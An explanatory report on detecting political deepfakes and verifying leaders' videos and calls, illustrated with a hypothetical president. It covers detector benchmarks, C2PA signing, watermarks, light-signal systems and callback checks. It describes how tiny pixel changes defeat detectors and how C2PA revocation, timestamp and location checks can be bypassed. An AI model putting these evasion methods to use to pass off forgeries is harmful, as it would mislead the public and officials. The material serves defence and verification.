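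Cakiroglu and colleagues also built their own detector, Tau-Anchor, which had an AUC of 0.941 on CivicBench. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, it caught 77.9% of the fakes, while the six published detectors caught at most 36.4%. It did best on speeches, catching 88.5% of the fakes, compared with 58.4% for protests. Frame rate doesn't explain its lead, because its AUC was 0.957 when the researchers used only real clips with the same frame rate as most of the fakes.

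However, Tau-Anchor did much worse on the official statements in DF26, with an AUC of 0.715. That was still far better than the published detectors, none of which exceeded 0.462. CivicBench contains only fully generated clips, so Tau-Anchor's success there doesn't show that it would catch a real video of Korvin with an altered mouth.

None of these three tests used sound, so their results don't show whether software can detect audio-only fakes like the Biden robocall or the Slovak recording.

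### Altering a clip to mislead a detector

A person can change a clip's pixels before uploading it. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether tiny changes could hide a fake from a detector or make it flag real footage as fake. The smallest changes moved each pixel by at most one step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale, which a viewer would be very unlikely to notice.

After changes of that size, none of the six published detectors caught more than 4.5% of the fakes. Four of them flagged nearly all of the altered real clips, and the other two flagged 35% and 77%. Tau-Anchor did much better, as the table shows.

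| Largest change to any pixel | Fakes Tau-Anchor still caught | Real clips it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 8% |
| 1 step | 73% | 12% |
| 2 steps | 67% | 14% |
| 4 steps | 59% | 22% |

The false-alarm rate starts at 8% instead of 5% because a large share of the real clips in this part of the test were legislative debates, which Tau-Anchor flags more often.

Altering a clip changes its label only if the alteration can move the clip's score across the threshold. The largest possible shift in score grows almost in proportion to the size of the alteration, so clips with scores close to the threshold change label first. Cakiroglu and colleagues reduced this shift by building Tau-Anchor on a network already trained on altered images. They also trained Tau-Anchor to score fakes further above the threshold.

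These tests assumed an opponent who knows exactly how the detector works. That is realistic for software that anyone can download, but less so for a tool whose owner keeps the details private. For this reason, Boháček and Farid decided against releasing their Zelensky model publicly and offered it to reputable news organisations and government agencies instead. But outsiders can't easily check how well a private detector works.

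Making real footage look fake is particularly useful to a politician who wants to deny what it shows. Suppose one of Korvin's allies slightly alters the genuine film of her accepting cash, so that a respected detector classifies it as fake, and posts the altered copy. Her spokesman can then cite the detector's result. The best response is to test the original file from the guest's phone, so witnesses have good reason to keep their originals.

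### What a flag means

The chance that a flagged clip is fake depends on the detector's error rates and on how common fakes are among the clips it checks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, which is close to Tau-Anchor's performance on unaltered CivicBench clips. If a platform runs the detector on 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, it will flag 80 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips. Only 80 of the 575 flagged clips, or about 14%, will be fake.

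If half of the 10,000 clips are fake, the same detector flags 4,000 fakes and 250 real clips, so a flagged clip is fake about 94% of the time. The table also shows the chance that an unflagged clip is fake.

| Share of clips that are fake | Chance a flagged clip is fake | Chance an unflagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 17% |

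If a detector flags 80% of fake clips and 5% of real ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 16. Flags from two such detectors multiply the odds by 256 only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Detectors trained on the same examples, like the nine in the DF26 test, may well make the same mistakes.

Nearly all the videos on Korvin's official account are genuine. If one in 1,000 is fake, a detector's flag on her routine weekly message is almost certainly a false alarm. But suppose that at three in the morning the account posts a video ordering the army to withdraw, which contradicts her speech the day before, and nobody at her office answers the phone. An editor might reasonably think it as likely as not that the account has been hacked, and a flag would raise the chance that the video is fake to 94%. If the detector doesn't flag it, there is still a 17% chance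 that it is fake, which is far too high for a newsroom to report the order as genuine.

These figures apply only if the detector performs as well on Korvin's video as it did in testing. If a forger had lip-synced the video or altered it to avoid detection, the detector might catch far fewer than 80% of such fakes, and the absence of a flag would be very weak evidence that the video was real.

Even a correct flag doesn't prove deception. While assembling their real footage, Cakiroglu and colleagues had to remove 14 clips of AI-animated portraits that the White House had uploaded. Flagging these clips as AI-generated would have been correct, even though they were official releases.

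### How expert teams combine tools with other evidence

Lin and colleagues needed reliable labels before they could test any detector, so they hired ten people to judge each item from the picture and the accompanying post, without searching online. The researchers then re-examined every item that fewer than eight of the ten had called fake, and every item that anyone had called real. They consulted fact-checks by Snopes and Agence France-Presse, looked at who had posted or shared each item and from which country, and compared it with known political events. They discarded a few items that were still too ambiguous.

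Some of the most useful clues don't depend on how the file was made, so they remain useful as generators improve. For example, the database's coders record whether a politician had already died by the supposed date of a video, and whether the person who posted an item admitted that it was fake.

Two kinds of evidence, the findings of three forensic teams and the café's own pictures, indicated that the café video of Netanyahu was real.

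For the video of Korvin at her lectern, investigators would first look for the earliest and least compressed copy, since later copies may have lost forensic traces or been altered. They could then search for older footage with the same gestures and background. Finding it would expose a lip-synced fake even if a detector had missed it. A watermark reader might also show that an AI tool had processed the file.

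The flags, furniture and microphones can show whether the room is the one it appears to be. A visible clock, the daylight or Korvin's public diary can show whether she could have been there at the time. Investigators would also want to find out who posted the clip first and to ask her office about it through a contact they already had. These checks take hours, so an official on a live call doesn't have time for them.

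When a detector's result conflicts with evidence of this kind, the evidence is usually stronger. If three broadcasters filmed the speech from different angles, a detector that flags it as fake is almost certainly wrong. If the detector doesn't flag a video that supposedly shows Korvin live, but she was on an aircraft at the time, the video is either fake or old.

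## Can a genuine address carry proof of its origin?

President Korvin's office can help people identify her real videos by attaching a signed record to each genuine address. Anyone can then check who issued the file and whether someone has altered it since. The office can also light the room so that every recording of a speech carries a hidden signal. Neither method shows that her words are true or that she spoke them freely. Most genuine footage people see online still has no usable record.

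### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose that, on the morning after the fake withdrawal order, Korvin records a real four-minute address telling the army to hold its positions. Her staff use Content Credentials, the standard of an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

When the recording ends, the camera calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that depends on every byte. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make another video with the same hash.

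The camera then writes the record, which the standard calls a manifest. It contains the hash and statements about the file, such as when it was recorded. Under C2PA's guidance for developers, the record must indicate whether someone created the file from scratch or opened an existing one for editing. A video from an AI generator must carry a code that identifies it as AI-generated.

The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one.

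A public key doesn't identify its holder, so the record also includes a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to a named holder. The viewer's software has a list of authorities it accepts. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust in a record on the signer's identity. That signer is often the maker of the camera or editing software, not the person who used it. Korvin's office would therefore need its own certificate or an additional signed statement of identity, an extension that the media security company Irdeto describes.

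Next, an editor in the press office cuts a cough and adds the state seal. The editing program lists these changes in a second record, which includes the first, and signs it with its own key. A broadcaster that adds subtitles does the same. If someone changes "hold your positions" to "leave your positions" without signing a new record, the video no longer matches the recorded hash. A forger could write and sign a new record for the altered video, but the certificate would not name Korvin's office.

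The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on its list. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate. If these checks pass, the viewer learns who signed the file and what they declared about it. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has an interest in promoting it, which makes this caution somewhat more credible.

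The record often fails to reach the viewer. Recompressing a video changes its bytes, which invalidates the hash even when the picture looks the same, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). Social media platforms recompress most uploads, so a platform has to sign its own copy to keep the protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that screenshots and most upload paths remove the record entirely. C2PA's own security guidance says that the standard offers no protection against complete removal.

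Young and colleagues recommend hiding an identification number in the picture as a watermark. If the record of the picture's origin is missing, software can read the number and fetch the record from a database. They consider this the most reliable combination available. However, a match that tolerates compression is less exact than a hash match, and *Authenticated Contradictions* warns that a forger may be able to make false content match a genuine record. A careful viewer would compare the picture with the original that the record describes.

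### Signing a speech while it is still going on

There is no finished file to hash while Korvin is still speaking, so Content Credentials sign a live video in segments. Streaming services already cut live video into segments of one to ten seconds, and each one is signed separately. Version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026, offers two methods for live video (C2PA, 2026).

The lighter method uses temporary keys. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation*, the documentation for an open-source checking tool, describes a stream that begins with a file holding the full record and a set of session keys. Each later segment carries a number, a hash of its content and a small signature made with one of those keys. The player checks all three as the segment arrives.

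Korvin's address has 60 four-second segments. If an intruder alters segment 31, its hash fails. If the intruder removes it, the numbers jump from 30 to 32 and the player reports a gap. The player also reports repeated or out-of-order segments. A gap is a reason to check the official recording, but it doesn't prove tampering, because a bad connection can also cause one. Session keys expire after a set time, which limits what a thief could do with one.

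The other method, explained in the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation*, puts a full record and the previous segment's identifier in every segment. Software can then verify each segment without the opening file, but the stream gets larger. In a test by the company Unified Streaming, session keys added 0.56% to the data, while earlier work had reported that full records added about 5% to low-quality streams.

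The checking tool returns no result for an unsigned segment, and its sample code skips the segment. The developers of each video player must therefore decide how to handle an unsigned segment in the middle of a signed speech. The player should warn the viewer, because keeping a reassuring icon on screen during that segment would do more harm than showing no icon at all.

Live signing also doesn't reach many of the channels that matter in a crisis. As of September 2026, it covered one family of streaming formats, according to IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), a session at a broadcasting trade show. It did not cover MPEG-TS, which broadcasters use widely, or WebRTC, which carries many video calls. Ordinary radios don't check signatures either, so a signing system in the Kremlin would not have helped the listeners in Belgorod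 who heard the fake Putin address.

### Weak points in the standard

The cryptography behind these signatures is old and well tested, but in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found serious problems in how versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard use it.

The most serious problem for a government is that verification tools aren't required to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in late 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. If someone stole the signing key of Korvin's office, some viewers would still see signatures made with it reported as valid, even if the office revoked the certificate within an hour.

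Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the tools displayed the new date without a warning. This matters for proof of life, where often only the date is in dispute. Even an accurate timestamp shows only when the file was signed. Khamenei's staff could have signed one of his pre-war lectures in August 2026, and the signature would have carried an August date.

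The standard lets a camera leave some data, such as the location, outside the signed part of the file so that users can delete it for privacy. The researchers changed the location on an image from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and the checking tool displayed the false location.

Some signatures also stop working over time. A file from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had altered it. By comparison, American officials must keep federal election records for 22 months. The specification provides for trusted timestamps, which are meant to let software validate old signatures indefinitely, but signers don't have to use them.

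Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence. That seems too strict for a new address from a known office, since a journalist can call the office the same day to check. The advice is fair for archives and for any video whose date or place is in dispute. The researchers think most of the faults can be fixed. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, dealt with none of the remaining ones.

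Cameras pose a separate problem because their owners can take them apart. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera without a network connection can't provide a high-confidence record. They want manufacturers to keep the signing key in a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the rest of the device can't read. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how well the signing device protects its key, but this will help viewers only if checking tools display it clearly.

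### Marks left by AI tools

Makers of AI tools can also mark the synthetic media their tools produce. OpenAI puts SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in the images and audio its tools generate, and attaches Content Credentials to the images as well. These credentials are signed records that contain more detail than the watermark, but taking a screenshot removes them. The watermark often survives a screenshot or light cropping, though heavy compression can destroy it.

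OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* introduced a public page in May 2026 where anyone could check an image for these marks. By November the page also accepted audio and PDF files. It doesn't accept video, as OpenAI has closed its video generator, Sora, but fact-checkers have got round this by uploading stills. In October, in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), Sarah Thompson uploaded a still from the video, and the page found a SynthID watermark.

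OpenAI's page detects only OpenAI's marks. Google's chatbot Gemini can read SynthID too, but it detects only content from Google's own tools, according to a Google help page quoted by Lead Stories. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture of Korvin therefore has to try each company's detector. A fake will pass all of them if it was made with an open model that leaves no mark, or if compression has removed its watermark. Finding no watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real, and the forgers with most at stake are the least likely to use a tool that marks its output.

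Finding a watermark is much better evidence, but it shows only that a particular tool processed the file. OpenAI warns that the mark doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated or edited. The Google watermark in Khamenei's portrait came from editing a real photograph. If a newspaper used an AI tool to brighten a still from the dark film of Korvin accepting cash, the still would carry a watermark, and her spokesman could truthfully say that experts had found signs of AI in it.

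Young and colleagues call deliberate versions of this "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. They suggest that checking sites should mark the edited part of a picture and show a thumbnail of the original. A reader could then see that the newspaper had changed the brightness and not the envelope.

### Putting the signal in the room

All these methods depend on whoever filmed the scene or made the software. At a public speech, dozens of people may film on their own phones, and few of their files will carry a signature. Two groups of researchers have tried to solve this by hiding a signal in the light at the event.

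Noise-coded illumination, from Cornell University, makes lamps flicker slightly in a pattern that looks random but follows a secret code. Every camera in the room records the flicker. Someone who knows the code can extract a rough, time-stamped copy of the scene from any recording, according to TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes*. If a forger has replaced Korvin's face or cut a sentence, the copy will not match the video. If several lamps use different codes, the forger has to fake several copies that all agree. In tests, the method worked despite compression, camera movement and different lighting.

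Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) make two criticisms of it in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)*. A trained analyst has to interpret the extracted copy. The code also does not depend on what happens in the room, so a forger might be able to reuse a valid signal from a genuine video.

The VeriLight system projects a light signal tied to the speaker's face. A small unit near the lectern films the speech. Every 4.5 seconds it condenses the movement of the lips and face into 150 bits, and it does the same for the speaker's identity over a slightly longer period. It adds a code computed with a secret key and projects everything as a faint flicker onto a patch of wall or lectern. A verification service that shares the key can find the flicker in anyone's recording, check the code, and compare the encoded bits with the face in the video.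 The prototype's projector cost $299.

For the main test, 20 volunteers read speeches aloud in front of four cameras, and the researchers made more than 2,000 deepfakes from the recordings. VeriLight detected all of them, with an AUC of at least 0.99 for each type of fake. Ten ordinary detectors had AUCs between 0.34 and 0.96 on the same material. Most of VeriLight's errors were genuine videos flagged as fake. It also failed to find the signal in 36 of 2,400 videos, all from one volunteer's session.

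Short alterations are harder to catch. When a forger changed at least 1.35 seconds of a 4.5-second stretch, the AUC was 0.90 or higher. For changes of roughly half a second to a second, it fell to 0.72. Adding or removing the word "not" can take less time than that. But if the replacement is even a few frames longer or shorter than the original, everything after it no longer lines up with the signal, which exposes the forgery.

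VeriLight works when the camera stays still, has the whole patch of light in view, and is within 3 metres of the speaker and 60 degrees of straight ahead. Optical zoom extends the distance, which cameras in a press pen at the back of a hall would need. Light brighter than about 4,000 lux, roughly 20 times a normal room, can overwhelm the signal, so VeriLight can't be used for a speech in full sun. The prototype also does not check the sound or the background. It would not detect a new voice dubbed over unaltered lips, though viewers might notice the mismatch.

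Schwartz and colleagues designed VeriLight to catch fakes that pass for real, and they don't address genuine recordings that are dismissed as fake. A matching signal would still help to defend a genuine speech against a false denial. It wouldn't help with the recordings politicians most want to deny, such as one of a politician taking a bribe, because they wouldn't install a VeriLight unit at those meetings.

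### Who uses these methods

Many organizations support Content Credentials. In February, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA's news page. The share of videos people watch that carry a record they can check is probably tiny, though these figures don't measure it.

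Cameras that attach C2PA credentials have been slow to arrive. Leica released the first consumer model in October 2023. Irdeto reports that Sony followed with a professional video camera in 2025, and that Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photographs. The BBC, a co-founder of C2PA, began attaching credentials to some of its verified news footage in March 2024.

Platforms have joined the coalition more readily than they have shown its records to users. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made Sora video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description, where few people look. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled about 30% of 516 AI-made test posts. Both tests are more than a year old. They measured how often platforms warn users about fakes, so they are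 only indirect evidence of how often platforms would show viewers the signature on a genuine address.

Governments have done the least. The French embassy in Washington hosted a briefing on the standard in October 2024, and Arizona ran its pilot. In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts published guidance encouraging organisations to adopt Content Credentials. One of Golaszewski's co-authors works for the NSA, so opinion within the agency may be divided.

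In February 2024, weeks after a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice, his adviser Ben Buchanan said the White House was working on a way to verify its statements cryptographically. An executive order from October 2023 had already called for guidance to help federal agencies authenticate their content. No working system became public before Biden left office, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in January 2025. The plan appears to have lapsed. The White House under Trump has since posted AI-made pictures and videos, so its signature would not prove that a scene was real.

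### Testing signatures against the known cases

The cases from 2026 and earlier years give a fair idea of when a signature would have helped. The table describes a scenario in which the leader's office had signed all its genuine addresses.

| Case | What signatures could have shown |
|---|---|
| Zelensky "surrenders", 2022 | That the clip lacked his office's signature, if viewers knew to expect one |
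| Putin "declares martial law", 2023 | Nothing to people listening on an ordinary radio |
| Slovak vote-rigging recording, 2023 | Nothing, as nobody expects a signature on a secret recording |
| Netanyahu in the café, 2026 | That his office issued the video, which the doubters already assumed |
| Khamenei's lectures, 2026 | Who released the footage, but not when he gave the lecture |

A signature is most useful against an outsider who impersonates an institution that people trust. The people who thought Netanyahu was dead believed his office was lying, so a signature from it could not have changed their minds. A recording signed by an independent news agency's camera would have been better evidence.

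At present, a missing signature is very weak evidence that a clip is fake. Suppose 2% of genuine clips reach viewers with a readable record and no fakes do. A missing record then raises the odds that a clip is fake by a factor of only 1.02 (1 ÷ 0.98). But if Korvin's office signed everything, and 95% of the genuine videos on its own website kept their records, a missing record on that site would raise the odds twentyfold (1 ÷ 0.05). Her office could make its signatures useful without waiting for the platforms, as long as it signed every video and the public knew where to check. A single unsigned emergency address, recorded on an aide's phone during an attack, would make the system less reliable just when people needed it.

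The reliability of a signature also depends heavily on where the office keeps its signing key. If the publishing system signs every upload automatically, an intruder who takes over the system can issue a fake order to withdraw with a valid signature. That would be worse than an unsigned fake, because newsrooms would have learned to trust the signature. Keeping the key on separate hardware and requiring two officials to approve each use would make this much harder, but would also delay a real emergency address by a few minutes.

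However signing keys are arranged, they cannot protect the public from the people who legitimately hold them. When Korvin is in the clinic, her chief of staff can sign the New Year greeting made with her cloned voice. The record should disclose that AI produced it, but the chief of staff's own team fills in that disclosure. Similarly, a signature on the Myanmar army's video of its prisoner could have shown that the army released the file, which everyone knew, but not whether the man was speaking freely.

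Outside witnesses are the best remedy for this. If Korvin is well enough to record a greeting, she may be well enough to meet camera crews from three rival broadcasters, each signing its footage with its own key. Her chief of staff could forge a video alone, but would need help from all three newsrooms to fake that visit.

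## How can officials check who is on a live call?

An official who doubts a caller's identity should hang up and call back on a number they already have. This would probably have exposed the impostors in the four best-known cases, and it works however good the fake is. Tests that look for flaws in the caller's face or voice can add evidence, but the most recent figures for them come from a trial with six volunteers.

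### How the known impostors were discovered

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba. Kuleba had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. *Deepfake Ukrainian diplomat targeted US senator on Zoom call* (Cluley, 2024) reports that the request for the call came by email on 19 September.

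The caller's questions made Ben Cardin suspicious. GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle* reports that the caller asked about the coming American election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake. Stars and Stripes (2024) wrote only that the caller "probably" used one. The Senate's security office thought the caller was trying to get Cardin to comment on a candidate.

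The impostor who posed as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, used messages instead of a live call. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* describes a Signal account created in mid-June 2025 with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July, but it is unclear how the department had found out. ASIS International notes that the display name looked like an email address but wasn't a working one. A test message to it would probably have bounced.

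The Singapore case did the most damage. A businessman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton account, not a government one, asked for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz and included a letter of guarantee supposedly signed by Wong. The businessman signed a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone else about the request.

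He then joined a Zoom conference that seemed to include Wong, Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment company BlackRock. The apparent Wong closed the meeting by acknowledging the man's attendance. Afterwards a supposed lawyer persuaded him to transfer at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million, according to Beltran (2026), *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*). Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) says that he became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May. That exposed the fraud, and contacting the Secretary before paying would have exposed it too.

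The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) reports that all the speech in the meeting came through one account and didn't match the speakers' lips. Investigators concluded that the scammers had laid false audio over pre-recorded video. An unexpected question to Wong would probably have exposed the recording, though the host of a call can keep a guest muted.

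A case from June 2022 shows why people should be careful about calling an impostor a deepfake. The mayors of Berlin, Vienna, Warsaw and other cities spoke by video to a man who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, had planned her call days in advance, and her spokesperson told DW that the first 15 minutes were unremarkable. Giffey became suspicious when the caller asked her to send young Ukrainian men back to the war zone.

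Officials in Berlin quickly announced that the call was apparently a deepfake, and Budapest's mayor blamed "professional deepfake technology". But Fortune (2022) reported that the journalist Daniel Laufer had matched published images of the call with frames from real footage of Klitschko. Human Rights Watch (2022) described the manipulation as largely low-tech, and two Russian comedians claimed responsibility. If the callers reused real footage, as Laufer's match suggests, a detector that looked for a generated face might have found nothing wrong. Officials who have been tricked have a motive to believe that the technology was sophisticated.

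Cardin and Giffey both became suspicious because of what the caller said, not how he looked. An impostor who asked more ordinary questions might have gone undetected, and the call would then be missing from lists of known cases.

### Five checks, from strongest to weakest

This order reflects how much an impostor would need to control to defeat each check. It isn't based on measured success rates.

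Calling back is the strongest check because the official chooses which number to dial. An impostor may control the invitation, the video and the caller ID, but can't answer the real leader's phone. The number has to come from an independent source, such as a list the two offices exchanged in person. If the businessman in Singapore had replied to the WhatsApp message or the Proton email, he would have reached the scammers again.

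Calling back through the same app can also fail. *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, June 2026) warned that Russian intelligence officers were taking over the messaging accounts of current and former officials by tricking users into revealing codes and recovery keys, not by breaking the encryption. A call back to a stolen account reaches the intruder, so officials need to check a suspicious Signal message with an ordinary phone call to the leader's office. Even that fails if the office is part of the deception, as when President Korvin's chief of staff speaks for her while she is in the clinic.

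Confirming through a second institution helps with that problem, because an embassy or a foreign ministry's duty officer may be able to find out where the leader is. *Discussion Paper* (2023), on real-time deepfakes, suggests asking whether the real person is on a call at that moment. However, an embassy may know only that a call was scheduled, may have accepted the same false invitation, or may respond too slowly at night. Other people on the call don't count as a second source, because whoever runs a fake meeting can invent them too, as the scammers in Singapore did with fake representatives of the country's central bank.

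Two leaders can also agree a code word in advance. The person who receives the call should ask for it and never say it first. A code word fails if an intruder can read it in a messaging account or if others heard it on an earlier call. A fresh word for each call is safer but easier to forget, and an impostor can claim to have forgotten it. The check shows only that the caller knows the word, so an aide who has learned it can pass.

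An authenticated meeting account shows that a participant signed in with an account that the leader's office manages. This would have stopped someone who had only typed Rubio's name into a profile, but it does not stop someone who has stolen the account or borrowed the leader's laptop. Foreign guests often join through a link without signing in, and the screen then shows whatever name they typed.

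Personal questions are the weakest of the five. Leaders' lives are well documented, staff take notes of their private meetings, and notes leak. Suppose the real Korvin would correctly answer a question about last month's dinner 90% of the time, and a well-briefed impostor 30% of the time. A correct answer then cuts the odds of an impostor only to a third of what they were (0.3 ÷ 0.9). A wrong answer is more informative and multiplies the odds by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1), but the real Korvin would also answer wrongly in one call out of ten.

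### Asking the caller to move

A challenge-response test asks the caller to do something a real person can do easily but real-time software may render badly. For example, a sharp turn of the head or a hand across the nose can make it hard for face-swapping software to find the performer's features or blend the edges of the new face. The request should be random, so that the forger can't record a response in advance. A random request would also have exposed the false Klitschko if the forger was using old footage.

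In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) recorded 47 people performing eight such actions and made fakes of them with three programs. One program, which animated a still picture, failed most of the actions so obviously that the researchers left it out of their test with human judges. The 43 judges, who had first passed a test on spotting visual faults, were right 81.2% of the time, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.886. The researchers' own software had an AUC of 0.801, while two existing detectors did little better than guessing.

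Those figures are now mostly of historical interest because the fakes came from older generators. Even at the time, they would have overstated how reliably fakes could be detected on a real call. The judges knew what to look for and had no relationship with the person on the screen. The software's scoring formula compared a fake with a genuine recording of the target doing the same thing, which an official on a call wouldn't have. The actions also made real people look somewhat more suspicious.

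In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (October 2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues tested a detector against two widely available face-swapping tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with a swapped face. In each session, the person held still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions. The detector, which had not been trained on output from either tool, had an AUC of 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when its scores were averaged over the actions.

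The table gives the AUC for each kind of action.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did, probably because this tool handles objects in front of the face well. In GOTCHA, covering the face with a hand had been the most effective of the eight actions and moving the head the least effective. The two studies measured success differently, but the advice to ask a suspicious caller to wave a hand in front of their face seems out of date. Most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance, so they don't show which request is best.

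The complete system, which also checked that people finished each action in time, missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. At these error rates, if one call in 100 were fake, only about 8% of rejected callers would be impostors. A rejection is therefore a good reason to ring back, but too weak as evidence to accuse the caller of being an impostor.

Firc and colleagues also found that people using a face swap took a median of about one second longer to complete an action, but response time alone had an AUC of only 0.732 for detecting the swap. A slow connection could produce the same delay. The study had six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, and tested two tools, so it supports the general approach better than any particular number. It doesn't show how well an official could detect a face swap by eye.

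Similar tests exist for telephone calls, where there is no face to examine. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) asked callers to produce sounds that voice-cloning software handled badly. Listeners identified 72.6% of the clips correctly on their own and 84.5% with help from software. Voice clones have improved greatly since then, so accuracy is probably lower in 2026.

### Changing the light on the caller's face

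Someone on a video call usually sits in front of a bright screen. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, used software that changes what the screen displays, which slightly changes the light on the caller's face. The software then measures whether the face in the video changes as expected. The caller doesn't have to do anything, which is an advantage when the caller may be a head of government. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes a related method that displays a pattern and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes.

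One way to check a caller is to see whether the light on their face matches what is on their monitor, but screen light is faint, and daylight or a ceiling lamp can drown it out. Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, trained software to make this check. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for always giving the same answer. Their method used ordinary screen content, so a deliberately chosen pattern might do better. In GOTCHA, people confused real and fake clips when a flash went on and off.

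No one seems to have tested active illumination against the face swaps of 2026. A test would be useful because face swaps are designed to keep the performer's lighting, and the performer is also sitting in front of a screen, so the swapped face could change colour just as a real one would.

### What official guidance recommends

The FBI first warned about this kind of impersonation in May 2025. Its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors pose as White House staff, cabinet members and members of Congress. They discuss a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. Some then ask for an introduction to another official, which would make the next approach more convincing.

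The FBI advises people to look up the supposed caller's phone number independently and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number or platform, the recipient should confirm the change through the old one. Nobody should share a login code. The FBI also recommends that families use a secret word, but applying this to governments goes beyond its advice.

The advice is still to look for distorted hands and unnatural movements, with the caveat that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. These signs have become less reliable. People who looked for odd hands decided that Benjamin Netanyahu's real press conference was fake.

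Other official advice focuses on what is being requested. Singapore's police tell the public that government officials will never ask for a money transfer over email, phone or video. The US Department of Justice says that its Criminal Division staff will not use text messages, Signal or WhatsApp to ask for money. These rules work even against a perfect fake because the recipient doesn't have to judge the face. They are harder to write for diplomacy, where ministers sometimes make unusual requests by phone.

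Governments are also losing confidence in automated checks. In June 2026 India's Home Ministry warned that deepfakes might defeat the "liveness" tests banks use to confirm that a customer is a real person in front of a camera, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026).

### A minister with twenty minutes

Suppose the defence minister of a country bordering Velmark gets an unscheduled video call at 10.40 at night. The caller looks and sounds like President Korvin. She says an attack is coming and asks him to move an air-defence battery across the border by 11. She also asks him not to tell his staff because, she says, one of them is leaking information.

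The request for secrecy would rule out the two strongest checks, so the minister should refuse it. He tells the caller he will answer in ten minutes. One duty officer rings Korvin's office on the number the two governments exchanged in person, and another rings the embassy in Velmark's capital. The crew prepares the battery to move but leaves it in place. If Korvin's office says she is at a dinner and puts her on the line, the minister knows the first call was fake.

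An official may worry that checking a caller's identity will offend a real president. *Discussion Paper* describes a similar problem with employees, who may continue a call that software has flagged if an angry boss insists. Governments can help by agreeing in advance to ring back after every urgent request, so that calling back doesn't imply distrust.

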